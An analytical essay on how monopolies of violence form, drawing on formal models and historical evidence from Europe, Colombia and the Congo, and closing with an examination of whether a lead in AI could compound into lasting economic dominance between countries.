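Suppose there are ten such people, θ = 4, m = 0.5 and total production is fixed. If the elite taxes half of what it controls, the two occupations pay equally well when eight people join the elite and two become warlords. The elite then controls 89% of production, and each person receives about 5.6% of the total. If the elite taxes only a quarter, the occupations pay equally well with five people in each. Moderate taxation is good for producers but makes joining the elite less attractive.

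Van Besouw and colleagues find that where output depends strongly on people's effort, the elite keeps taxes low to avoid discouraging work, and more people then choose to be warlords. Large coalitions form where output responds little to effort, which allows higher taxes, or where the elite gains a lot by fighting together. In the example, if θ rises from 4 to 6 with a tax rate of one half, one of the two warlords does better by joining the elite, so greater strength can lead rivals to submit without a war.

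The model compares settled outcomes, not the transitions between them, so it has no direct result about speed. But it assumes that warlords take everything because their hold on territory is uncertain, and a faster-growing elite would make their future even less certain. Warlords who expected to keep their privileges would have reason to join early, while those who doubted the elite's promises would have reason to take what they could and fight.

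Sometimes each armed group can block a merger. Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, models two elite blocs that form a unified government only if both agree. Either may refuse because it would lose local patronage and command of its own forces. Foreign money can make refusal easier by covering the costs of staying divided, if it arrives whether or not the blocs unite. Aid that a government can use to pay for disarmament helps consolidation, which fits Powell's point that outside aid can help to buy off an opponent. Spruk applies the model to Palestine to interpret that case, not to test the model.

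Elites may also avoid centralisation because it can unite the people they rule. In *The Political Agenda Effect and State Centralization*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2016) consider a country with several regions, each with its own elite. If citizens organise locally, the local elite can satisfy them most cheaply with payments to that region. If they organise nationally, they demand public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads or schools. Citizens value these goods more than local payments, so they put more effort into building their ability to fight for them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the political agenda effect.

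Citizens might unite before the elites do, but the elites would then unite against them. Citizens who are already well organised in their own region may lose from this, since they would face a stronger opponent in order to help citizens elsewhere, so they may prefer to bargain alone while the elites stay divided. Centralising the state removes this reason not to unite, because the elites have already joined forces. The elites may therefore leave force divided even though each would like more power. They may even be less willing to centralise when public goods are more valuable, because national demands would then be harder to resist.

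Britain between 1758 and 1833 illustrates the effect. The sociologist Charles Tilly found that disputes at the start of this period mostly concerned local people and issues. As taxes, public debt and the national administration grew, people formed associations and held meetings to make demands of the national government. In Malaya after the Second World War, Malays set aside local loyalties and united against a British plan to merge separately ruled territories.

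Mass opposition can also lead elites to centralise. A communist rebellion in Malaya led the authorities to strengthen the central government, and elites in Indonesia united behind a stronger state after a mass communist party arose in the 1960s. These cases support the claim that when one side organises nationally, it encourages the other to do the same, but they don't show that fear of this response usually keeps elites from centralising.

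The prospect of citizens organising might not deter a ruler from seeking a monopoly of violence if the ruler expected to disarm local powers first. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, citizens can respond to centralisation as soon as it happens, but in Tilly's account national politics took about 75 years to develop. However, local powers already have weapons, and the prospect of being disarmed quickly would give them more reason to fight at once.

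## How have monopolies of force arisen in practice?

European rulers built their monopolies of violence at home over several centuries, by taking control of armed force from lords, towns and smaller princes. None gained a monopoly over the whole continent. In 1500, by Tilly's count, Europe contained more than 500 states, would-be states and statelets. Most rulers had few tax powers and hired mercenaries when they needed an army, and the most powerful nobles were often above the law. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2012) describes how a handful of centralised states had replaced these states and statelets by 1800.

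### Money and war in Europe after 1500

Tilly's explanation is that war made states, because rulers who couldn't pay for armies didn't survive. But Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue that medieval Europe and China between 475 and 221 BC didn't produce strong central states, although both were constantly at war. China fits their argument badly, since one of the warring states, Qin, conquered all the others and governed them through its own officials, but medieval Europe still needs explaining.

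In their model, two rulers each decide how much tax collection to take over from local nobles. Taking over more brings in more revenue, but a ruler has to buy off or fight the nobles who lose out, and this costs more in a divided country. Revenue pays for war, and the winner takes the loser's future revenue.

Whether war encourages reform depends on how far money decides who wins. In a simplified example, the ratio form gives each side's chance of winning, with revenue in place of arms. The ruler of a cohesive country can raise his revenue from 60 to 120 while his rival collects 30. The ruler of a divided country can raise his from 30 to 50 while his rival collects 120. The table shows what each ruler would gain from reform, before subtracting any political losses.

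| Ruler | Peace | War, m = 0 | War, m = 2 | War, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive country (60 to 120) | 60 | 30 | 69 | 65 |
| Divided country (30 to 50) | 20 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

If money has no effect on who wins a war (m = 0), each ruler has an even chance of losing any revenue he adds, so war halves the gain from reform. When money matters a lot, the cohesive country's ruler gains more from reform than he would in peace, because extra revenue also helps him seize his rival's. The other ruler is so likely to lose that he has little reason to raise more revenue. At m = 4, he would refuse a reform that cost him 5, although in peace he would accept one that cost 19.

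Money also affects who starts a war. As in the earlier examples of conquest, the poorer ruler has reason to attack when m is low, and the richer ruler has reason to attack when m is high. Gennaioli and Voth find a similar pattern with a different contest success function.

They argue that money became decisive because of what historians call the military revolution. Monte San Giovanni, a fortress near Naples, had held out against medieval sieges for up to seven years before French artillery breached its walls in a few hours. Engineers responded with thick earth and brick bulwarks that could withstand cannon but were extremely expensive. Soldiers with firearms needed constant drill, so governments began to keep standing armies, and later navies. Military costs regularly made up 80% or more of government spending. The major powers together collected 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 and about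 4,400 tons in 1780.

To test whether money had come to matter more, Gennaioli and Voth collected the results of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 and compared the two sides' tax revenues. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, though some battles were draws, so the poorer side didn't necessarily win most of them. A larger revenue advantage didn't improve the richer side's chances. After 1650, the richer side won more often, and its chance of winning rose with its revenue advantage. A larger population made no consistent difference in either period.

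Their regressions support this less firmly than the simple comparison does. They could use only 257 of the battles, 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is about 38% larger after 1650, but both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them is only about a third of its standard error. The later estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If revenue is used as a measure of arms in the ratio form, the estimates correspond very roughly to an m of 0.7 or 0.8 before 1650 and 1.0 afterwards. The earlier value is close to Hwang's estimate for seventeenth-century battles.

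Battle outcomes may also understate how much money mattered. Roger Boyle, a soldier and statesman, wrote in the 1670s that armies now fought twenty sieges for every battle. If money helped mainly by letting a government hold out longer, it probably affected whole wars more than single battles.

Gennaioli and Voth also compared tax collection in 17 European states. They estimated how divided each state was from its size, its ethnic or linguistic diversity and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300. They looked for fifty-year periods in which a state collected less tax, relative to wages, than in the previous period.

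| Period | Cohesive states with falling tax pressure | Divided states with falling tax pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0% | 12.5% |
| After 1650 | 12.5% | 33% |

Divided states were therefore more likely to fall behind after 1650, and a third of the time they went backwards. Before 1650, both cohesive and divided states increased their tax collection more slowly than average when their neighbours often fought each other, but after 1650 only divided states did.

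These comparisons rest on few cases and are not presented as proof that costlier war caused the divergence. Trade, religion and administration were changing at the same time. But the fall in tax collection among divided states is hard to explain if war simply forced every ruler to build a stronger state. It fits the view that some rulers gave up because they expected to lose. In Poland, the extreme case, nobles could block reform because their assembly required unanimity, and neighbouring states eventually divided the whole country among themselves.

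### Castles as a record of who held force

Tax revenue is only indirect evidence of who controls weapons. Cappelen and Hariri (2022), in *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State*, proposed a more direct measure, the share of a territory's castles that the crown controlled. A noble with a castle could hold out against his king, so a king who controlled every castle would have come close to a monopoly of violence.

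*The State and the Monopolization of Violence* (*Comparative Political Studies*, July 2026) uses the share of castles owned by rulers to measure how far they had monopolised violence between 1000 and 1700. It presents this as the first such measure. The researchers sampled castles from national registries and recorded who owned each one in each year, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Castles* project page. They then added up the castles within each historical state. The results matched historians' accounts of how royal power grew in Denmark, Sweden and England.

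Cappelen and Hariri see a gradual monopolisation of force from the late Middle Ages onwards, according to Desierto and Koyama's *Castles* (2026). Desierto and Koyama used the same data to plot the crown's share in three kingdoms between 1088 and 1500 and found no upward trend in any of them. The share was about 24% in England and 8% in France, and it never rose above 39% in Castile. Both accounts can be right, because the three series end in 1500, before European governments grew fastest, and the three kingdoms may not be typical.

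The disagreement is mainly about what private castles show about a king's power. Desierto and Koyama point out that a king often had the right to use a vassal's castle in wartime, while the men who ran royal castles could be fairly independent of him. They also argue that castles made barons more willing to join a kingdom, because a baron who could defend himself had more reason to trust the king's promises. Philip Augustus, who greatly enlarged the French crown's lands around 1200, gave castles to lords who could hold territory for him. A low royal share of castles is therefore not good evidence that a king was weak.

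It is still evidence that force was distributed, because a loyal baron with a castle could become disloyal. Desierto and Koyama cite their earlier work on the English rebellion of 1215 against King John, which found that barons were more likely to join if rebels in their family networks held more castles. The measure therefore seems better at showing who could resist the king than how well he governed.

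Gunpowder makes the crown's share of castles a less reliable measure of its control over force in later centuries. Desierto and Koyama attribute the decline of private castles to artillery, not to the growing power of governments. If castle walls no longer stopped an army, nobles had less reason to maintain them, and the crown's share could rise without nobles giving up any useful force. The measure also counts a small tower and a great fortress equally, and it misses nobles who kept armed followers but had no castle.

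### Why elected politicians may leave armed groups alone

A modern government may be able to establish a monopoly of violence and still not want one. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) studied Colombia between 1991 and 2006, when right-wing paramilitary groups controlled parts of the country. In their model, these groups can influence how people vote and prefer some politicians' policies to others', so a politician they favour loses votes if he disarms them.

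A politician who disarms paramilitaries that support him loses the most votes where he would otherwise do badly. Suppose paramilitaries can deliver 80% of a region's vote to their preferred presidential candidate. By disarming them, he would lose 10 percentage points there if he would have won 70% without them, but 50 points if he would have won only 30%. The model therefore implies that armed groups should last longest where they support the winning candidate and he has few other supporters.

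The Colombian data were broadly consistent with this. Regressions and case studies indicated that paramilitaries significantly affected both legislative and presidential elections. The groups tended to persist where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with similar preferences, and more so where those candidates would otherwise have been weak. Votes in the legislature also suggested that the executive and the paramilitaries exchanged favours.

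The study's main weakness is that paramilitaries chose where to operate. Remote regions, or regions with strong guerrillas, might have had both persistent paramilitaries and unusual voting without any bargain. A president might also have left the paramilitaries alone because they were fighting guerrillas he wanted to defeat. The evidence fits the electoral explanation but can't completely separate it from these others.

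Most of the formal models assume that a ruler gains directly from holding more force. But an elected politician gains from staying in office, and armed groups can help him do that. If a government holds back from fighting an armed group for this reason, a stronger army wouldn't necessarily change its policy, because the policy doesn't depend on the group's strength in battle.

### What happened when rebels could no longer tax

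Evidence from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo bears on Olson's claim that a bandit who expects to stay will tax people instead of plundering them. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) uses survey data on 239 villages there. By 2008, the FDLR, an armed group that included perpetrators of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, held a local monopoly of violence in 18 of them. It taxed all 18, ran courts in 94% and had a tax administration in 83%. A village paid about $500 a year in poll tax, while the group's raids on these villages brought in about $83 each.

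In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops began an operation against the group, which had around 6,000 fighters. By the end of the year they had driven it out of most of these villages and into a nearby forest. But the army didn't have the resources to defeat the group or guard every village, so the group's fighters could still come back for raids of half an hour or an hour, usually at night.

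Henn and colleagues compared the change in these villages with the change elsewhere. The share of villages the group taxed fell from 96% to 17%. The chance that it pillaged a village in a given year rose by 23 percentage points, from an average of 9% before the operation. Raids in which fighters forced villagers to work, often to carry away the villagers' own goods, also became more common. The value stolen rose by an estimated $371 per village per year, but this figure is very uncertain (standard error $265).

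Former fighters gave the same explanation as Olson. One said that those who pillage do so "because they know they cannot stay". In the earlier example of a ruler's promise, the least that a patient ruler could credibly promise to take was 28 of every 100 units. A 90% chance of losing control each year would raise that to about 93.

Henn and colleagues checked several other explanations. Attacks by other armed groups didn't increase significantly. The FDLR's pillaging in the villages it had held outside this area didn't increase significantly either, so a general breakdown of discipline seems unlikely. Few raids appeared to be punishment for helping the army. The result was similar when the comparison accounted for events that affected the whole surrounding district.

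The biggest weakness of this evidence is that 17 of the 18 villages were in one chiefdom, so something else that happened there in 2009 could have affected nearly all of them. The operation also took away the group's current income, not just its future income, so hungry fighters might have raided even if they expected to return to power. But raids brought in around $800 per village in 2011, more than the poll tax had, and need alone doesn't clearly explain why the group had passed up such profitable raids before. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the poll tax was only one of the group's taxes.

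Only 22% of villages under the group's rule considered their security effective, compared with 38% elsewhere. The government's operation ended the group's harsh local monopoly without replacing it, and left the villages with an armed group that no longer had a reason to restrain itself.

### Rival elites in a laboratory

Konrad and Skaperdas predict that rival lords will waste resources fighting over people to tax. In *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson tested a similar idea by paying people to play elites and peasants, whom the instructions called "castles" and "people". Each session had twelve participants. The four who did best in a number game became elites, and the other eight became peasants. They interacted through computers for 33 minutes.

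A peasant could earn 10 cents every five seconds, but only by living in an elite's territory while that elite invested 2 cents. The elite could capture the peasant and take some of the earnings by force, but doing so destroyed part of the earnings. The elite could seize at most 4 cents, which left the peasant with 0.9 cents and wasted 5.1. The elite could also free the peasant and hope for a voluntary payment. If a free peasant paid 6 cents, each of them would end up with 4, compared with 2 for the elite and 0.9 for the peasant under capture. But a free peasant could also pay nothing or leave.

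Elites could attack each other too. An attack cost 24 cents and sent all of the victim's peasants back to neutral ground, where any elite could take them. A shield cost 24 cents a minute and gave each peasant an even chance of staying.

In their experiment, Rogers and colleagues varied how many peasants each elite could hold. When there were more peasants than places, elites had no need to compete for peasants and took much more tribute from them. When elites had room for more peasants than there were, they fought each other much more.

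Competition therefore gave the peasants some protection from their rulers but made the rulers more violent towards each other, which fits Konrad and Skaperdas's argument. The experiment provides little evidence about how a monopoly arises, because no elite could eliminate another or gain a permanent advantage from an attack. The researchers also chose how much damage force did, and people playing for small sums over half an hour may take risks that real warlords wouldn't.

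### Did wealth come before force?

Monopolies of force usually required some existing wealth. Cappelen (2024), in *No Centralization Without Population*, found that parts of Europe that lost more people to the Black Death later had a smaller share of crown castles, and the difference lasted for centuries. Fewer people probably meant less to tax, but the plague also changed much else, so this may not be the only reason. In the Congolese data, half of the villages under FDLR rule had a coltan mine, compared with 12% of the others. Henn and colleagues also cite earlier research in the region, which found that armed groups began to act like governments where they could raise enough revenue from taxes.

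Rulers then used force to gain more wealth. After Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled the province's tax revenue by using salaried officials and suppressing the local assembly. During the Seven Years War, Frederick the Great extracted enough from occupied territories to cover between a third and a half of Prussia's costs. Strength also helped rulers overcome rivals at home. In *Taking out the church, bringing in the state*, Cappelen and Hariri argue that the Protestant Reformation was more likely where rulers were already strong enough to confront the Church, and that it strengthened them further.

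However, an early lead in force was a poor predictor of later strength. The table gives the size of five powers' armies and navies, in thousands of men, from figures that Gennaioli and Voth reproduce.

| Power | 1550 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 163 | 126 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140 | 150 |
| England | 66 | 188 |
| France | 57 | 268 |
| Austria | 9 | 253 |

The two largest forces in 1550 were the two smallest in 1780. Spain collected high taxes in Castile, but its attempts to tax its other territories encouraged them to break away. In the models, the R that matters is the wealth a ruler can use, which may be much less than his country's total wealth. How much he can use depends partly on how many people inside the country are able to refuse him.

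### Did costlier weapons favour the rich?

After 1650, the richer side probably did win more often, if "richer" means having more tax revenue. This fits the earlier result that fixed costs help the richer side, since a half-built fleet or modern fortress is of little use. But the advantage was moderate. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the richer side's revenue advantage raised its chance of winning a battle from about 55% to 63%.

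Expensive forces were also much better at taking territory than at stopping small raids. In eastern Congo, the government and the United Nations had five times as many soldiers as the rebels and won control of the villages fairly quickly. The rebels could still plunder those villages, because a raid needed only a few armed men and somewhere to hide. None of this evidence covers a weapon that only one country can make, such as nuclear weapons, which only the United States could make for a short time after 1945.

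### How long did consolidation take?

Monopolies of force took centuries to develop in Europe. The crown's share of castles in England, France and Castile showed no upward trend for four hundred years. The major powers' combined revenue rose twentyfold between 1500 and 1780, which is about 1.1% a year, or a doubling every 64 years. Over the same period, Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth, an average drop in the ratio of only about 8% a decade.

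Changes this slow gave rulers time to copy each other's fortifications, drill and tax offices, and gave weaker states time to find allies. These changes were also far slower than the shifts in power that make war unavoidable in Powell's examples, although Europe was at war most of the time anyway. Poland still fell, even though it had time to respond. Its nobles could see the danger but wouldn't agree to the necessary reforms.

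Local monopolies can appear and disappear much faster. The FDLR's pillaging of its own villages declined steadily between 2005 and 2009, which suggests that its control was becoming more secure. An outside army then took most of that territory in about ten months. A small territory with a few thousand fighters is easier to take than a country.

### The states that disappeared

Gennaioli and Voth's tax data cover only 17 states, while Tilly counted more than 500 political units in 1500. States that lasted were more likely to leave continuous tax records, so the sample contains few that disappeared early. Unusually, Poland was large enough to leave good records before it disappeared.

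Studying only the states that survived can make war look better at building states than it was. Suppose there are 100 small states, half of which have good tax systems. Over a century, war eliminates 10% of the states with good tax systems and 60% of the rest. Of the 65 survivors, 69% have good tax systems, even though no ruler has improved one. A historian who studied only these survivors might conclude that war had led rulers to get better at collecting taxes. The fall in tax pressure among divided states is valuable evidence partly because it shows some states weakening before they could disappear from the records.

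The battle data may also overstate how much the military value of money changed. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, poorer rulers start wars when money matters little, and richer rulers start them when it matters a lot. If attackers tend to choose moments that favour them, the richer side's poor results before 1650 may partly reflect the poorer side's choice of when to fight.

Castle registries may also leave out losers. If rulers demolished private castles so thoroughly that nobody later registered them, the registries would overstate the crown's early share and understate its later rise. The Colombian and Congolese studies have less of this problem because they observed armed groups while governments were still failing to remove them. But each covers a single country for less than 25 years, which is too short to show whether a monopoly of violence will eventually follow.

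## Could a lead in AI become lasting economic dominance?

Early modern European rulers who fell behind usually had generations to copy their rivals. A lead in AI could widen much faster if AI raises a country's income and the country spends the extra income on more AI. Sytsma (2026) modelled this loop in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the American research organisation RAND, to find out when followers catch up and when they fall further behind.

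A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance without a large outside shock. The term covers only income and resources, so a leader with this advantage might still be unable to coerce anyone. Coercion also depends on whether the leader can turn wealth into military force.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which may be countries or alliances. Each produces a single good using capital, human labour and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any work a person can. The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

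- Technology (x) is how much more the leader gets from each unit of labour, human or artificial.
- Deployment (z) is how much more AI adds to the leader's workforce than to the follower's.
- Hardware (h) is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

Each gap is a logarithm. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. After a temporary head start, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

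change in x = φ + λx·x + b·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, and φ, ξ and ψ are the head start, which fades to zero. The three λ terms are own-feedbacks, the effects of each gap on its own growth. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader; at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which many writers call an intelligence explosion.

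The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (b, which Sytsma writes as β). Better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The leader's deployment slows if it gets ahead of its hardware (τ).

How quickly these gaps raise income depends on how fast investment responds. If capital adjusts fast and costs both blocs the same, the income gap is x + z, so a leader with a twofold combined advantage in technology and deployment has twice the follower's income. If capital adjusts slowly, the same leader starts with about 1.6 times the follower's income and reaches twice only after years of investment. Combining fast or slow investment with plentiful or scarce hardware gives four cases.

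| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adjusts fast | The loop between technology and deployment decides the outcome | The loop between technology and hardware decides it |
| Investment adjusts slowly | The same loop decides, but incomes diverge later | A loop through technology, hardware and capital decides |

### When do the gaps settle?

With plentiful hardware, the gaps settle if λx and λz are both negative and their product is larger than b·ρ, the product of the two cross-feedbacks. Suppose λx is −0.1 and λz is −0.2, so their product is 0.02. If b and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If b and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps grow without limit, even though each gap would close by itself. The report's appendix derives the same condition for fast and slow investment, so slow investment can delay divergence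 but not prevent it.

Divergence can be slow. In the second example, the logarithmic gaps eventually grow by about 5.6% a year, doubling every 12 years. A leader with twice the follower's income would therefore have four times as much as the follower after 12 years, and a hundred times as much after about 34.

Scarce hardware replaces this loop with one in which income buys hardware, more hardware allows more use of AI, and that use improves the technology. The gaps then keep widening if b·μ is larger than λx·(λh + μ). With λx at −0.1, λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.015, so the gaps close if b is 0.2 and keep widening if b is 0.4. A hardware shortage can therefore protect a leader rich enough to get the hardware it needs before its rivals do.

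The model's test for a hardware shortage is odd, though. It treats hardware as limiting deployment whenever the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, but a country runs short when it has too little hardware for its own needs, regardless of how much its rival has.

### What the simulations assumed and found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of each rivalry.

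| Quantity | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Own-feedback of technology (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of past research; at the top, estimates of self-improving AI |
| Own-feedback of deployment (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Own-feedback of hardware (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use (b) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
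| Better technology to wider use (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Income to hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI spending of 0.3% to 10% of national income |
| Hardware brake (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Output of a unit of AI labour, relative to a person's | 1 to 16 | Round-the-clock work, perhaps at four times human efficiency |
| Head start in each gap (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 a year | Deliberately wide |

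Of 4,000 runs, 2,024 (about 51%) reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. About 21% were heading back to parity. In the remaining 28%, the gap was widening, but so slowly that the leader's income ended up only about 30% above the follower's on average. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely.

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
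|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap, but that share depends heavily on the range chosen for λx, so it isn't a probability. Under the model's stability conditions, every run with a positive λx diverges. The range extends further above zero than below it, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). If the range had stopped at zero, hundredfold gaps would have been rare in the results.

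The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a series of assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress doubles the effective computing power behind AI about every six months, and supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. To simplify, Sytsma also assumes that half of this progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying by the follower. The second of these assumptions comes close to assuming the answer, because the main dispute is over how much of the leader's gain would survive copying.

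Of the 82 runs without an intelligence explosion, 80 reached a hundredfold gap through the hardware loop and two through technology and deployment alone. Sytsma attributes the rarity of the second route partly to how few combinations of values allow it. Yet about 86% of the random draws with a negative λx would diverge if hardware were plentiful. Hardware shortages therefore seem to keep most of these draws from diverging, and any argument that AI leads will fade on their own should probably depend on those shortages.

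### How much could a follower do?

The follower can try to slow the leader down. In the simulations, it started doing so once the leader's income was five times its own, and it used one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and the means to make them, which slows its research and its building. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

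| Runs | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No intelligence explosion | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion because its medium version lowers λx by only 0.04. If λx is 0.3, it falls to 0.26, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. Without an explosion, the same policy weakens several parts of a feedback loop that was barely strong enough to cause divergence. These last results come from about 80 runs, so the exact percentages matter less than the large difference between runs with and without an explosion.

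Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This holds fairly well for intelligence explosions, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps at the earliest starting points and far fewer at later ones. It holds less well without an explosion, where strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points and, at a fivefold gap, prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial. A follower that is unsure which kind of rivalry it faces still has reason to act early, much like the declining side in Powell's models.

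The policies also assume that the follower can withhold something from the leader. A country that lags in both technology and hardware may have no such leverage unless it controls an input the leader needs.

### What if AI can't fully replace people?

The main model assumes that AI labour can replace human labour completely, so a country can keep adding AI workers without running short of people. An appendix to the report assumes instead that AI is an imperfect substitute for people. The effect of adding AI labour then depends on how easily AI replaces people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, and on how much AI labour the country already has. The table uses the appendix's formula to show approximately how much the effective workforce grows when AI labour increases by 10%.

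| AI labour compared with human labour | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth as much | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A hundred times as much | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible when AI is an imperfect substitute for human labour, though its timing changes, and that there is no general rule for whether the gap grows or shrinks. The appendix considers elasticities of substitution above 1. The last column of the table uses an elasticity below 1, which describes an economy where people do something essential that AI can't. In that economy, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, and the leader's additional deployment no longer covers its cost. Much of the disagreement about economic dominance is therefore about whether any such human bottleneck will last.

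The model leaves out other things that could help the follower, including alliances and faster copying when the gap is large. Sytsma notes that with faster copying, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. The model also assumes that AI systems work reliably and stay under their operators' control. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, drops the assumption of reliability. In its scenarios, even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents can compound into a decisive competitive edge, including for a country that doesn't have the best AI.

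### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a leading country might come to produce nearly all the world's output just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone. This argument is simpler because it doesn't depend on separate gaps reinforcing each other. Davidson calls the essay speculative.

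Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries both grow at 3% a year and one is a year behind, the leader is always 3% richer. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought uses a formula in which output heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Its simplest version is

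output = 1/(time left)

where the country's growth rate always equals its output. Suppose the follower travels the same path a year behind the leader.

| Leader's time left | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Time for the leader's output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 5 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.1 years | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 18 days |
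| 0.01 years | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 2 days |

No real economy can reach infinite output, so the formula must fail at some point, and the size of the ratio depends on when it does. If the growth rate stops rising once output doubles every year, the leader ends with twice the output of a follower one year behind. If it stops rising once output doubles every month, the leader ends with about 4,000 times as much. Forethought thinks that doubling within weeks may be physically possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

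Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. If the United States cut itself off with a quarter of world output, the other three quarters could outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought considers that possible because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

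No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be expensive. Chip manufacturing alone depends on work done in many countries. But a country whose output doubled every few months could soon recover from even a large loss, and it could cut its ties gradually rather than all at once.

Members of a winning alliance might also turn against each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members should foresee this, as the allies do in Polborn and Polborn's model. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government can stop parts of the country from breaking away.

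Copying is the objection that Forethought takes most seriously, since others can buy, imitate or steal technologies that the leader has to discover. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might then teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany, where those robots would build the next generation. To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It considers such an effort most likely to come from an American-led alliance trying to exclude authoritarian states, or from a small group that has seized power in the leading country.

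Even then, followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. The leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources.

A company faces a much harder task than a country. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires machines and buildings worth $1 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the monopoly lasts another nine months, the company's capital has to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to pass the rest of the world's. The author at first expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, but later came to think faster growth was more plausible if AI software had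 improved greatly first. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

### How far behind are the followers?

The easiest way to observe the speed of copying is to compare closed AI models, which only their developers can run directly, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of capability. In May 2026, it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

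Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, when the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make followers look closer than they are.

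How much a lag this short matters depends on how fast the economies grow. If two economies were four months apart on the same path and output doubled every year, the leader's output would be 26% higher. If output doubled every month, it would be 16 times as high. Sytsma's simulations also produced hundredfold gaps after head starts of three months, mostly where λx was positive. A short lag therefore does little to rule out lasting dominance unless it stays short as AI improves.

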